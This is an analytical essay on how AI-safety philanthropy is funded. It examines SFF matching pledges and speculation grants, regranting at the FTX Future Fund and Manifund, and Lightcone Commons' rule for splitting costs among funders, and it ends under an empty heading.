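Experiments with fundraising letters give some idea of how much matched money is new. In the best known, reported in Dean Karlan and John List's *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), an American political non-profit wrote to about 50,000 previous donors. It sent a third of them an ordinary appeal and offered the rest a match of $1, $2 or $3 for each dollar they gave. The offer raised the share of people who gave from 1.8% to 2.2% and donations per letter by 19%, not counting the matching money. The larger matches worked no better than $1 for $1.

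If a match raises donations by 19%, then $100 of every $119 given during the match would have been given anyway, and only 16% of the money is new. The table applies this figure to the charity in the example, with a pledge of $100,000 at three different rates.

| Matching rate | Donations needed | Multiplier if all donations are new | If half are new | If 16% are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25x | $400,000 | 2.29 | 2.14 | 1.49 |
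| 1x | $100,000 | 1.71 | 1.39 | 1.13 |
| 4x | $25,000 | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.03 |

A low matching rate gives the biggest boost, provided the charity can raise the money. It therefore suits organisations that already expect large donations, and the multiplier is most likely to be too high for those organisations.

Karlan, List and Eldar Shafir (2011) tested a smaller match in *Small Matches and Charitable Giving*, in appeals to nearly 20,000 past donors to a charity. Some were offered $1 for each $1 they gave and others $1 for each $3, which is close to SFF's lowest rate. The evidence that either offer worked was weak. Active supporters tended to respond well, while people who had stopped giving either did not respond or gave less.

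Announcing a large gift may work better than using it as a match. In *Matched Fundraising* (2011), Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul describe an appeal by the Bavarian State Opera for a children's programme. The average gift was €74 when the letter mentioned no other donor, and €132 when it said that someone had already given €60,000. When the letter offered the same €60,000 as a match, the average gift was €101 if each euro was matched with 50 cents, and €92 if it was matched with another euro. People seem to have taken the large gift as a sign that the programme was good, but given less of their own money when a match would add to it.

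This is a serious challenge to SFF's approach, since SFF already publishes its ordinary grants and could simply encourage other donors to read the list. But the experiments measured small gifts from people who received a letter. They provide little evidence of how a foundation would respond when deciding whether to give $500,000, particularly if it can ask SFF what the recommenders thought.

### The first two years

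According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn pledged $8.83 million to 29 organisations in 2025, about a quarter of the money recommended in that round. Another $0.88 million in pledges had first been awarded as speculation grants. Twenty-two of the organisations chose a matching rate of 1x and four chose 0.25x. To claim the full $8.83 million, the recipients together had to raise about $15.4 million, including $9.1 million that the four at 0.25x had to raise.

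FAR.AI was one of the four. Its pledge of $719,000 requires nearly $2.9 million in donations by September 30, 2026. FAR.AI had secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. Unless the pledge excluded FAR.AI's main supporters, less than a tenth of those commitments would be enough, if the money came from sources other than Tallinn and arrived in the right months. The pledge might then have attracted no new donors.

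The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for its 2026 main round shows matching pledges for 39 entries, totaling about $9.0 million. The largest, $1,426,000, is for METR. The total is similar to the year before, but the round was almost twice as large, so pledges fell to about 14% of it. Tallinn made all of the pledges, while Moskovitz gave only ordinary grants.

Moskovitz's arrival also makes the new pledges harder to claim. SFF does not count donations that come directly or indirectly from a funder of the round, and Moskovitz is a funder of the 2026 round. On a plain reading, this rules out grants from Coefficient Giving. In 2025, when Tallinn was the only funder, a grant from Coefficient could count. The 2026 pledges should therefore be a better test of whether matching brings in new funders.

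### What MIRI and Lightcone raised

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns the public about the race to build superintelligent AI, received the largest matching pledge of 2025. The pledge was worth $1,392,000 at 1x, with a deadline of December 31. Together with an earlier speculation grant of $215,000, it makes up the $1.6 million match that MIRI (2025) advertised when it opened its first fundraiser in six years, which had a target of $6 million.

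MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that donors gave $1,802,437 and that MIRI received the full match. MIRI had raised $514,853 by December 25. The other $1.29 million came in the last week of the year, including $582,427 on the final day. About 350 people gave, and the 195 new donors among them provided 38% of the money, or roughly $685,000.

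This was MIRI's best fundraiser ever, and many donors seem to have cared about reaching the full match. But it is hard to tell how much the pledge contributed. MIRI had not run a fundraiser since 2019, so there is no recent year to compare it with. Its leaders had also just published a bestselling book, and the pledge expired at the end of the American tax year, when many people give anyway.

Soon afterwards, MIRI received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor who wanted to meet the fundraiser's goal, and $10 million from Moskovitz. Moskovitz's gift was almost three times as large as the whole fundraiser, including the match. MIRI now has many more small donors than before, but most of its new money came from Moskovitz.

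Lightcone Infrastructure's pledge was for $500,000 at 0.25x, and its speculation grant brought the possible match to $650,000, which would have required $2.6 million in donations. But Lightcone offered donors a rate of only 12.5%, worth at most $325,000. It explained that Tallinn and SFF's parent company had helped it pay a $1.7 million settlement with the estate of FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. In return, Tallinn pays only half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone until the withheld half adds up to $1.29 million.

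Each dollar given to Lightcone brought in 12.5 cents of matching cash and took another 12.5 cents off what it owed. Lightcone said it needed about $2 million to continue as normal in 2026 and would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), Lightcone Infrastructure's online donation page, has shown $1,457,155 raised. If all of that was eligible, the match would add about $182,000 in cash. The match helped, but the threat of closure probably gave donors a much stronger reason to give.

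Small organisations can find the paperwork for matching pledges a nuisance. AI Safety Camp, which runs research projects for people entering the field, had a $110,000 pledge at 1x and advertised up to $50,000 in unclaimed matching money. Supporters who gave through Manifund had to email the camp a receipt and permission for SFF to contact them.

### Whether a match misleads donors

An advertised match suggests that giving $1 will cause someone else to give another $1. In 2011 GiveWell advised donors not to let such offers influence them, because the matching donor often intends to give the full amount regardless. A charity misleads its supporters if it advertises a match knowing that the donor intends to give the full amount anyway.

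SFF's pledges are more honest than that, because they have published limits and deadlines and Tallinn keeps any money that nobody claims. MIRI might well have received a large ordinary grant if it had not asked for a pledge, but by December it could no longer change that choice and had to raise donations to get the pledged money.

Even so, a particular gift may not bring in any matching money. A donor to MIRI had to guess whether it would reach $1.6 million without them. If they thought there was a 40% chance it would, they could expect each dollar to bring in 60 cents. On Christmas Day, with about a third of the money raised, falling short must have looked likely. MIRI's final total was about $200,000 above the limit, which suggests that most donors could have kept their money without reducing the match. The margin may have been smaller, because the total includes some money that arrived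 after the deadline, which SFF's rules exclude. MIRI's count in January was just over $1.6 million.

The value of a match also depends on what Tallinn would do with unclaimed money. Suppose a dollar does 10 units of good at MIRI and would do 8 at whatever Tallinn funds next. A matched gift of $1 moves one of Tallinn's dollars to MIRI, which adds only the difference of 2 units. The gift therefore does 12 units of good in total, rather than the 20 implied by an advertisement that promises to double its impact. The match does more good in the eyes of donors who disagree with Tallinn about his next choice. If they think it would do only 2 units, they would estimate that their gift does 18.

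SFF's best reply is that the programme is meant to let other people's opinions affect how much its grantees receive, and that people who give their own money have shown that their opinions are sincere. GiveWell rejected matching for Good Ventures because of this effect, but it had a research staff whose judgement it trusted more than the public's. SFF relies on a dozen part-time recommenders who often disagree, so it has more to gain from outside opinions.

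However, donations are a poor measure of quality when organisations differ so much in how well known they are. MIRI could appeal to thousands of readers and long-standing supporters. A new technical research group may have no donors to ask, however good its work is, and if it does not request a pledge, it also loses the boost in SFF's ranking. Deferring to foundations would avoid some of this problem, since they can investigate groups the public has never heard of. The rules allow this, but the announcements do not show whose donations claimed each pledge, so other funders cannot tell whether a fully matched organisation impressed another grantmaker or has a large audience.

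### Open Philanthropy's match for the LTFF

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, used a match for a similar purpose two years before SFF did. In August 2023 EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 that others donated to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) over six months, up to $3.5 million. EA Funds' infrastructure fund received the same offer.

The aim was to make the funds more independent of Open Philanthropy, which had long supported them. The chairs of both funds had also joined its staff. The chairs planned to step down, and the match was meant to help the funds replace Open Philanthropy's money with donations from others. A fund that makes its own decisions is more useful as a second opinion, particularly to applicants whom Open Philanthropy has rejected.

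A generous matching rate works against this aim. Other donors needed to give only $1.75 million to claim the full $3.5 million match, and two-thirds of the resulting $5.25 million would have come from Open Philanthropy. At 0.25x, the same donations would have brought in $437,500 from Open Philanthropy, or 20% of the total. But the LTFF, which was already short of money, would have had about $3 million less to spend.

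The match also lasted only six months, which is not long to build a base of regular donors. The LTFF shrank sharply in 2025 and closed the following year, though a lack of donations may not have been the only cause. A funder that wants to withdraw without leaving a gap could lower its matching rate over several years to give the organisation time to find other supporters.

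## Regranting and speculation grants

In regranting, a funder gives individual budgets to people who have useful knowledge but little money, and these regrantors choose the grants themselves. The funder, or a charity acting for it, usually checks only that a grant is legal and unlikely to do harm. Unlike a matching pledge, regranting lets people influence where a funder's money goes without giving any of their own.

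### Why funders delegate

Small grants are expensive to evaluate for their size. If a professional grantmaker spends 20 hours on an application at $100 an hour, the $2,000 cost is 0.2% of a $1 million grant but 40% of a $5,000 grant. Large funders therefore tend to avoid small requests, and Manifund noted in 2025 that Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000. A researcher who has supervised the applicant for months may already know most of what the grantmaker would learn in those 20 hours.

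Regrantors also increase the number of people looking for projects. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that a staff shortage had limited its technical AI safety grants, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. Regrantors can keep their research jobs, since Manifund asks for only about five hours a month. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because most experts know of a few good opportunities that nobody else has noticed. Favaloro also said Open Philanthropy had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. If so, a regrantor may help more by persuading someone to start a project than by reading more applications.

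A regrantor can also fund a project without persuading a committee. As in the S-process, a project needs only one enthusiastic supporter, which helps unusual projects but exposes the funder to the unilateralist's curse. A donor lottery also gives one person control of other people's money, but it picks that person at random, while a regranting funder can choose regrantors for their expertise and contacts.

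### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, a foundation that depended on money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried regranting on a large scale in 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* describes a first group of 21 regrantors. Staff screened their recommendations for possible harm, conflicts of interest and consistency with the fund's charitable purpose, and otherwise approved them by default. Staff were less willing to approve grants to organisations that other effective altruist funders already supported, because they mainly wanted to find new projects.

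By April the programme had grown to more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The fund set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. It also let more than 50 other people, who had no budget of their own, recommend grants through a short form. It assigned people to the two groups partly at random, which could eventually have shown how much difference a personal budget made.

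Nick Beckstead and colleagues (2022) reported 168 regrants totalling about $31 million in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. They preferred regranting to the fund's open call for applications, which had led to 69 grants worth about $26 million. They thought they would have missed most of the regranting opportunities otherwise, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, not counting the regrantors' own time. They usually approved a regrant within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on biological weapons and offered him funding to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to choose it over a job at a law firm.

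The staff also thought they would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. This suggests that regrantors helped mainly by finding projects, and only occasionally by seeing value that the staff could not. But the 80% figure mostly reflects the 11 grants of $500,000 or more, which made up $23 million of the total. It is weak evidence about the 110 grants below $50,000, which totaled only $2 million.

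More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while a few had spent their entire budgets and received more. The fund planned a fuller review after the trial ended in October, but FTX collapsed the following month.

According to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), the fund's staff resigned on November 10 and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many promised grants. Anyone who had turned down other work because of a promised grant could lose both. In comments on Beckstead (2022), *The FTX Future Fund Team Has Resigned*, readers asked whether FTX's creditors might try to take back money from people who had already received it. Lightcone's later $1.7 million settlement with the FTX estate shows that the risk was real.

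Other funders also lost a source of income. Earlier that year, the Future Fund had given Longview $15 million for Longview's own grantmaking. The Future Fund's AI spending would also have been hard to replace. It had given about $20 million to AI projects in roughly four months, almost as much as SFF and Lightspeed together gave to all causes in their late 2023 round. More than 100 people had been deciding separately how to spend the Future Fund's money, but all their budgets depended on FTX.

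### Manifund's regrantors and their budgets

Manifund started a smaller programme in 2023 with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor and some smaller grants. It also held unspent money from the Future Fund, but hoped to raise enough elsewhere to avoid the ethical questions about using it. Anyone can now add to a regrantor's budget, and Manifund asks large donors to give an extra 5% towards its running costs.

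| Period | Regrantors | Budget each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 launch | 14 | $50,000–$400,000 | About $2M |
| 2025 | 13 | $100,000 or more | $2.1M |
| 2026, basic plan | 10–15 | $100,000 | $2M |
| 2026, larger plan | 35 | $200,000 for 15 people, $50,000 for 20 | $5M |

In 2023 the anonymous donor nominated the regrantors with $400,000 budgets, and Manifund chose those with $50,000 budgets. By 2025 Manifund was looking for people who had judged projects well in the past, had time to look for new ones and knew parts of the field that other funders did not. It mostly avoided professional grantmakers, who could already get good projects funded. In 2026 Manifund changed its mind, and its *Who we'd like as regrantors* invites staff from Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic, on the grounds that they come across projects too small or strange for their employers to fund.

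Manifund is also recruiting people who want to regrant at least $50,000 of their own money. According to *Why self-fund your regranting*, Manifund can handle the legal work for grants to individuals and companies, which most charitable accounts cannot easily support. Manifund hopes that employees of AI companies, who have often been good regrantors, will now fund part of their own regranting budgets.

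A grant usually goes through four steps:

1. An applicant posts a public proposal, or a regrantor finds someone promising and asks them to post one.
2. A regrantor offers an amount and publishes the reasons.
3. Manifund checks that the project is genuine, legal and within its charitable purpose.
4. The recipient signs an agreement and Manifund pays.

In 2025, Manifund could get money into a recipient's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommended the grant. That period does not include the time it takes to interest a regrantor, so a proposal that nobody notices may wait indefinitely.

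Regranting is only part of Manifund's work. The roughly $5.9 million of donations it handled in 2025 includes money from other users of the site, such as $1.75 million from the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Manifund originally counted 234 grants for the year in its bulletin, but in the November 2026 edition it counts 144 distinct projects, because several people can give to the same one.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from the 2025 regranting budget, which lasted until mid-2026. The grants totalled about $2 million, and ten grants of $50,000 or more made up about 42% of that. The other 136 averaged about $8,500 and paid for things like conference travel, a few months of research, or software that other researchers use.

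### What happened after the early grants

Manifund's case for regranting relies on a few early successes, including these from 2023 and 2024.

| Recipient | Regrants | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training | $143,200 | Grew with money from SFF and Coefficient, then merged into Resolution |
| Rob Long, who researches AI consciousness | $7,200 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million |
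| Neuronpedia, which builds tools for studying AI models | $2,500 | Received money from the LTFF, SFF and others |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | About $37,000 | Grew from a part-time project to five full-time staff |

Manifund chose its examples as the best of its grants, partly by asking the AI model Claude to rank them all. The examples show that a regrantor can identify a good project early, but not how often this happened among the 201 projects that regrantors had supported by mid-2026.

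Timaeus is the best-documented case. In August 2023 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, provided most of its first funding, and three other regrantors added to the grant. Hubinger had mentored Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, in a training programme called MATS, so he already knew things about Hoogland that an ordinary grantmaker would have had to find out. SFF gave $455,000 later that year, and Coefficient made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient.

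Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates what the first grant, of $143,000, would have returned as an investment. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, the first grant would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting since it began.

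This estimate is too generous, because when a startup raises more money, it sells new shares and its first investors own a smaller part of it. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of the following three years, the return would be about 27-fold and the stake would be worth $3.9 million, less than Manifund's total budget. The 20% credited to Timaeus is also a guess, although about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. More importantly, the size of Coefficient's grant reflects what Coefficient expects from Resolution, and the research may turn out to be worth much more or less.

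In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Manifund's Jesse Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found other funding without the early regrants, in which case they mainly let it start some months sooner. Hoogland agreed that they had let Timaeus start months sooner, but was also fairly sure that the public support had played a significant role in winning money from SFF and others.

The *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, a guide to the field's research, attracted other funders on a smaller scale. Its co-author Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000. Two regrantors gave $9,000, enough for the basic version. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker then read about the proposal in a Manifund post and arranged another $5,000, and other donors gave $12,000. The total was well above the most Leech had asked for. Leech did not produce the polished report for policymakers that the larger budget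 was meant to include, so the extra money went towards the next year's edition.

### Grants that Manifund thought were poor fits

Richardson thought three regrants were poor uses of the programme, but did not call any regrant a failure. In one of the three, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, to try out a new test of AI models. The details were confidential, so other funders could not use the public page to decide whether to contribute. Epoch already had substantial support from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Richardson also worried that the test would help companies train more capable models, which could make the grant harmful, but too little information has been published to tell.

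The second grant was $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks to his own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, for a publication called *AI Frontiers*. Richardson liked the publication but argued that anyone who wanted to support Hendrycks's work could give to the centre directly. Hendrycks objected that it was only weeks old and that an earlier grant would have been a fairer example.

The third was $100,000 from Adam Gleave to SaferAI, a French group that Richardson thought might be growing faster than its leaders could manage. Gleave defended the grant, pointing out that SaferAI was one of very few such groups in the European Union with any influence and could not take money from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder. This is a persuasive response to concerns about funging, because the regrant could not replace an Open Philanthropy grant, but it does not address Richardson's concern about management.

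In these grants, Manifund founder Austin Chen saw a pattern of busy regrantors, each acting alone, giving large sums to organisations that already had plenty of money. He did not think such grants were always wrong, since an established group may sometimes use the money better than a new one.

Forethought, the largest recipient from the 2025 budget, partly fits this pattern. Five regrantors gave it $365,000, about 18% of the money, including $200,000 from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Nanda thought highly of Forethought's work and had asked it to apply, but Longview and Coefficient already supported it, so the large funders had not overlooked it.

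### Sharing, waiting and copying on a public page

A project's Manifund page shows its funding goal, how much each donor has given, and usually why. A regrantor can see that a colleague has covered most of the budget and offer only the rest. Regrantors can also split a cost without a formal agreement. In March 2026, four of them gave $10,000 each to Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for overseeing AI. Some use their comments to tell other donors about funding gaps. For example, two regrantors who supported Lightcone Infrastructure explained that it had trouble getting money from the usual funders.

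The same information can encourage people to wait. Chen recalled a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. Everyone thought both were obviously good, but it wasn't clear who should pay. A regrantor with $50,000 may save it for a project that only they know about and leave the popular one to others. The page makes this less risky, because they can check it later and step in if nobody else has.

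Public endorsements also make copying easier. According to Manifund, after Hubinger backed Timaeus, two other regrantors added money because of his endorsement. Richardson treats support from several regrantors as further evidence that a project is good, but the strength of that evidence depends on how independently they decided. With the same odds as in the earlier example of copied rejections, four independent endorsements raise the chance that a project is good from 50% to about 97%. If three of the four regrantors just copied the first, the chance rises only to 70%. The Timaeus endorsements probably fell between these two cases, since each regrantor could read the proposal.

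Full publicity also has drawbacks. Manifund tells people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere, and a commenter on its 2023 announcement pointed out that personal details on a page are easier to find if the person has an unusual name. The Future Fund, by contrast, kept its list of regrantors private.

### Outside criticism of Manifund

Manifund's 2023 announcement drew criticism of how it chose its regrantors. One commenter objected that Rachel Weinberg, who had little experience and was Chen's partner, had $50,000 to give away. Chen, who also had a $50,000 budget, replied that they both needed to use the site to improve it, and that the main donor had known in advance. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad but thought the practice had made the site much better. Another commenter suggested that $10,000 would have been enough. That seems right for testing software, although Chen argued that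 it would pay for only one typical grant.

Others worried that the regrantors all knew the same people. Manifund admitted that most of the first group came from the United States, particularly the San Francisco Bay Area. When someone asked for regrantors from Africa and Latin America, one regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America and that this had basically no effect on what he funded. If regrantors find projects through people they know, their contacts matter more than where they live.

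There has been some progress since then. The 2025 budget paid for a research group in Sydney and for travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference. But when Manifund listed the people it wanted for 2026, it named only one under the heading of interesting networks. That person was a student working at Constellation, an AI safety centre where two earlier regrantors have also worked. Three Manifund regrantors were the first reviewers for grantmaking.ai, according to *Find funding fast*. Someone who applies to both may therefore have both applications reviewed by the same person.

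### How speculation grants work

SFF also gives budgets to individuals, but it adjusts them based on what its recommenders later think of the grants. The programme started in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and a combined $4 million, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. The programme now has around 40 "speculators" with about $20 million, so the average budget has grown from about $200,000 to about $500,000. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the speculators, and Tallinn supplies the money. Some are anonymous, but those named publicly include Mowshowitz, Habryka and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

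Applicants fill in the same form as for a full S-process round. Any speculator can approve a grant, in principle within a week, but SFF says most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month. Payment to a charity typically takes another 20 working days, and sometimes up to three months longer. The process is slower than Manifund's but much faster than waiting for the round.

SFF deducts a speculation grant from whatever it recommends in the next round. If an organisation has received $50,000 and SFF then recommends only $30,000, the organisation gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000. SFF can't easily correct a payment it later regrets. In October 2026 it withdrew its recommendation for one researcher over public statements it found objectionable, but it had already paid a speculation grant.

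These grants also largely determine which applications enter the round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one. Recommenders can add an application without one, but rarely do. An applicant therefore usually has to convince a speculator first and then at least one recommender.

### How a speculator's budget grows

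Each grant reduces the speculator's budget. After the next round, SFF uses the recommenders' marginal value functions to estimate the grant's value. It values the best dollar in the round at $1, so a $50,000 grant can be worth at most $50,000. Tallinn then chooses a total amount to return to the speculators' budgets, and SFF divides it in proportion to the value of their grants.

Suppose Alice and Bob are the only speculators, and Tallinn puts back the $100,000 that they gave away.

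| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Grant | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Value according to the round | $33,000 | $17,000 |
| Amount put back | $66,000 | $34,000 |
| New budget | $216,000 | $184,000 |

If Tallinn puts back $150,000 instead, Alice ends up with $249,000 and Bob with $201,000. Bob's budget grows slightly even though his grant was worth about half as much as Alice's, because Tallinn has expanded the whole programme.

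Some speculators are also recommenders. SFF leaves out their curves when it values the grants they made as speculators, so they cannot directly reward themselves. They may still benefit if they persuaded other recommenders during the round's discussions.

The system gives speculators a reason to act early, since SFF values a $50,000 grant as the first $50,000 that Tallinn gives the organisation, and the first dollars are usually valued most. Speculators can gain by backing an obviously good project, whereas Manifund's regrantors can save their budgets by leaving it to other funders.

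### Whether the system rewards good judgement

SFF advises speculators who want a larger budget to make grants that recommenders in the next round will consider highly valuable. This rewards speculators for predicting what recommenders will like, which may differ from how much good a project will do.

Suppose a speculator can give $50,000 to either Project A or Project B. She thinks A will do 9 units of good per dollar, but expects the recommenders to value it at 30 cents on the dollar. She thinks B will do 6 units per dollar, and expects them to value it at 70 cents. If SFF adds $2 to her budget for each dollar of value the recommenders see, she can expect to get back $30,000 for funding A or $70,000 for funding B.

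If she expects her future grants to do 6 units of good per dollar, A leads to 630,000 units in total and B to 720,000. She might therefore choose B, the project she thinks is worse, to do more good later. But this calculation counts her whole future budget as a gain. Tallinn has fixed the total, so any money she doesn't get goes to other speculators, who will also do some good with it. B is better only if she expects to do at least 3.75 units more good per dollar than they would. A speculator who wants to do the most good should therefore usually choose A, even though B would give her more influence.

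Speculators have no money of their own at stake, and SFF tells them that they are free to make grants the round's recommenders are unlikely to value. The recommenders also change from year to year, which makes their tastes harder to predict. The recommenders' approval is evidence of quality, because they can compare all the applicants and discuss them. But they often have well under an hour for each application, so a speculator may do best with projects whose merits are quick to grasp.

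The system also rewards some grants that change very little. If the round would have given an organisation $200,000 anyway, a $50,000 speculation grant only delivers part of that money sooner. The grant adds more money when the round values the project less than the speculator did, but then the speculator ends up with a smaller budget. In SFF's published totals, speculation grants exceeded the later recommendations by about $0.85 million in 2024, $0.59 million in 2025 and $0.51 million in 2026, although these figures may leave out applicants that the round rejected completely. In 2026 the excess was less than 1% of the money distributed.

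Speculators make a bigger difference when they approve an applicant that no other speculator would have approved, since the recommenders might otherwise never consider it. SFF's formula does not distinguish this from approving a well-known organisation that several speculators were ready to support. A bonus for finding new applicants would help, but SFF would have to guess whether another speculator would have approved them.

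None of these programmes rewards people directly for what their grants achieve. Part of a Future Fund regrantor's pay depended on whether the fund later supported the projects they had started, and Manifund points to the large grants its early recipients went on to win. SFF values speculation grants at the end of the next round, often before the recipient has finished any work, and generally does not track what recipients do afterwards. It could hold back part of each speculator's reward for two or three years and base that part on results. This would test judgement better, but someone would have to evaluate the results, and speculators with unusually good judgement would wait years for a larger budget.

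## Lightcone Commons and splitting the cost among many funders

The S-process began as a way for a few funders to give through recommenders they had chosen. In July 2026 Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a version for many funders. Any trusted donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join, read the applications, and see how the others would share the cost before committing any money. Habryka's non-profit, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs it and tried something similar in 2023 called Lightspeed Grants.

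### Lightspeed Grants

Habryka had made grants for the LTFF and SFF for more than five years when he launched Lightspeed. He thought application forms were too complicated and answers too slow, partly because donors waited to see whether somebody else would pay first. Lightspeed's form was meant to take an hour or two, and applicants would hear back within 60 days. Those in a hurry could ask SFF's speculators, who used their existing budgets, for an answer within 14 days. A reply to readers under *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* describes the programme as a kind of spin-off from SFF, also meant to increase competition.

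Lightspeed had about five evaluators and used a program to split costs among them. The program worked out what each evaluator would fund alone, then refunded the overlap. If four evaluators each gave the same $1,000 to an organisation, the organisation kept $1,000 and each evaluator got $750 back to spend on their next choice. The program repeated this until almost nothing was left to refund. Under SFF's turn-taking, by contrast, the first recommender to reach a project pays for it.

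About 600 requests came in, for around $150 million in total, or $350 million if every applicant received the most it had asked for. Habryka found $15–20 million of grants that met the standard he had used at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the LTFF, and guessed that with more time he could have found another $5–10 million. Lightspeed opened with a budget of $5 million and organised $9.62 million of grants, which SFF counted within its own 2023 round at Tallinn's request. Speculation grants had already covered some of what Lightspeed recommended, so SFF counted that money only under speculation grants in its total outgoing funding.

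One observer complained that decisions had taken much longer than Lightspeed promised. Habryka replied that everyone had heard back about fast grants within two weeks, and that the main results came out at the deadline or a week or two later. Some rejections were later reversed when more money arrived.

Lightspeed never ran a second round. Habryka said that one of the main obstacles was, ironically, money. The 2023 round had cost $20,000 for each of five evaluators and taken about eight months of staff time, much of it his own. He estimated that he would need around $500,000 a year to continue, or about 5% of what the first round gave away. Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone that it would pay only for work on LessWrong, and soon stopped paying for that too. The FTX estate was also suing Lightcone, which made distributing millions of dollars awkward.

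### How the platform divides a bill

Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* compares giving with investing. Investors want to be first into a good company because early money buys the most equity, whereas donors would rather be last, since whatever others pay leaves them more to spend on causes that only they care about. The platform tries to solve this by settling everyone's share at the same time, using a rule they all know in advance.

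Each participant enters a funding order, the order in which they would hand out money if they were the only funder in the round. For example, a funder might put the first $200,000 into Project Alpha, split the next $300,000 between Alpha and Beta, and then add Gamma. Funders can also put evaluators in their orders, and the money they assign to an evaluator follows that evaluator's own order of projects. A funder can choose a few projects directly and leave the rest to evaluators they trust.

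When several participants want to fund the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose Funder A is giving $3 million and Funder B $1 million, and both want a $400,000 project fully funded. A pays $300,000 and B pays $100,000, so each spends 10% of its money. An equal split would take 20% of B's money but less than 7% of A's.

The funders split the cost of only the part that both want to fund. If B would fund the project only up to $200,000, the two split that amount, with A paying $150,000 and B paying $50,000. A then pays the other $200,000 alone, bringing A's total to $350,000.

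Each evaluator counts as a funder with the money assigned to them. Suppose B and a third funder, C, have $1 million each and both assign it to an evaluator named Alice, who therefore directs $2 million. If A and Alice both want to fund the $400,000 project, A pays three-fifths of it, or $240,000. The remaining $160,000 comes from the money Alice directs, so B and C pay $80,000 each.

The platform can recalculate all this whenever a funder joins, leaves or changes their mind. If B leaves the original two-funder round, A's bill rises to $400,000. If instead a new funder with $4 million joins and also wants the project, A pays $150,000, B pays $50,000 and the new funder pays $200,000.

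At the end of a round, every funder locks in an amount and an order, and promises to send the money within two months. Habryka will bar anyone who breaks this promise from all later rounds and try to find replacement funders for the affected projects. The threat of a ban gives funders a reason to keep their word, which the two funders in the earlier game lacked.

### Hiding an interest in a project

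A funder can still save money by leaving a popular project out of its order. The table shows what happens to the $400,000 project when A and B are each willing to pay for all of it if nobody else does.

| Who lists the project | A pays | B pays | The project gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Only A | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Only B | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
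| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If B hides its interest, it has $100,000 more for its next choice, and A has $100,000 less for its lowest priority. Their total giving stays the same. B therefore gains only to the extent that it prefers its own next choice to A's lowest priority, and it has no reason to hide its interest if the two funders want much the same things.

Suppose B values the whole project at 40 points, each $100,000 spent on its own next choice at 6, and each $100,000 spent on A's last choice at 2. If A pays for the project anyway, B gains 6 − 2 = 4 points by hiding. If A doesn't want the project, B misses the chance to fund it alone and loses 16 points, because the same $400,000 would bring B only 24 points elsewhere. Hiding is worthwhile for B only if it is more than 80% sure that A will pay for the project.

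A, the larger funder, would gain more by hiding its interest in the project but would also take a greater risk. It would save $300,000, but only if B put 40% of its money into a single project, which a cautious donor might refuse to do.

Habryka calls the splitting rule "good enough" rather than perfect, and values its flexibility. Mowshowitz, one of the first evaluators, thinks funders can enter their honest preferences and things will go well. They could game the system somewhat, in his view, but everyone would notice.

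That seems right for a funder who changes its order late. B can see in a simulation that A is about to pay, which removes the uncertainty that made hiding risky. But if B then drops the project, A has to pay $100,000 more and can respond, because the round closes only when every funder has approved its final grants. If the funders keep responding to each other's changes without settling, Habryka will arrange a compromise or, as a last resort, remove a funder. He thinks this is very unlikely. The same funders may also meet again three months later, and A will remember that B dropped the project.

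It is less convincing for a funder who never lists the project. Nobody can tell a donor who secretly likes a project from one who was never interested, particularly if the donor has no record of past grants. Mowshowitz says the new platform will have to carry over SFF's habit of honest play. But for most of its history, SFF had one main funder and about a dozen recommenders he had invited. That habit will be harder to maintain on a platform open to any trusted donor.

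### What counts as a fair share

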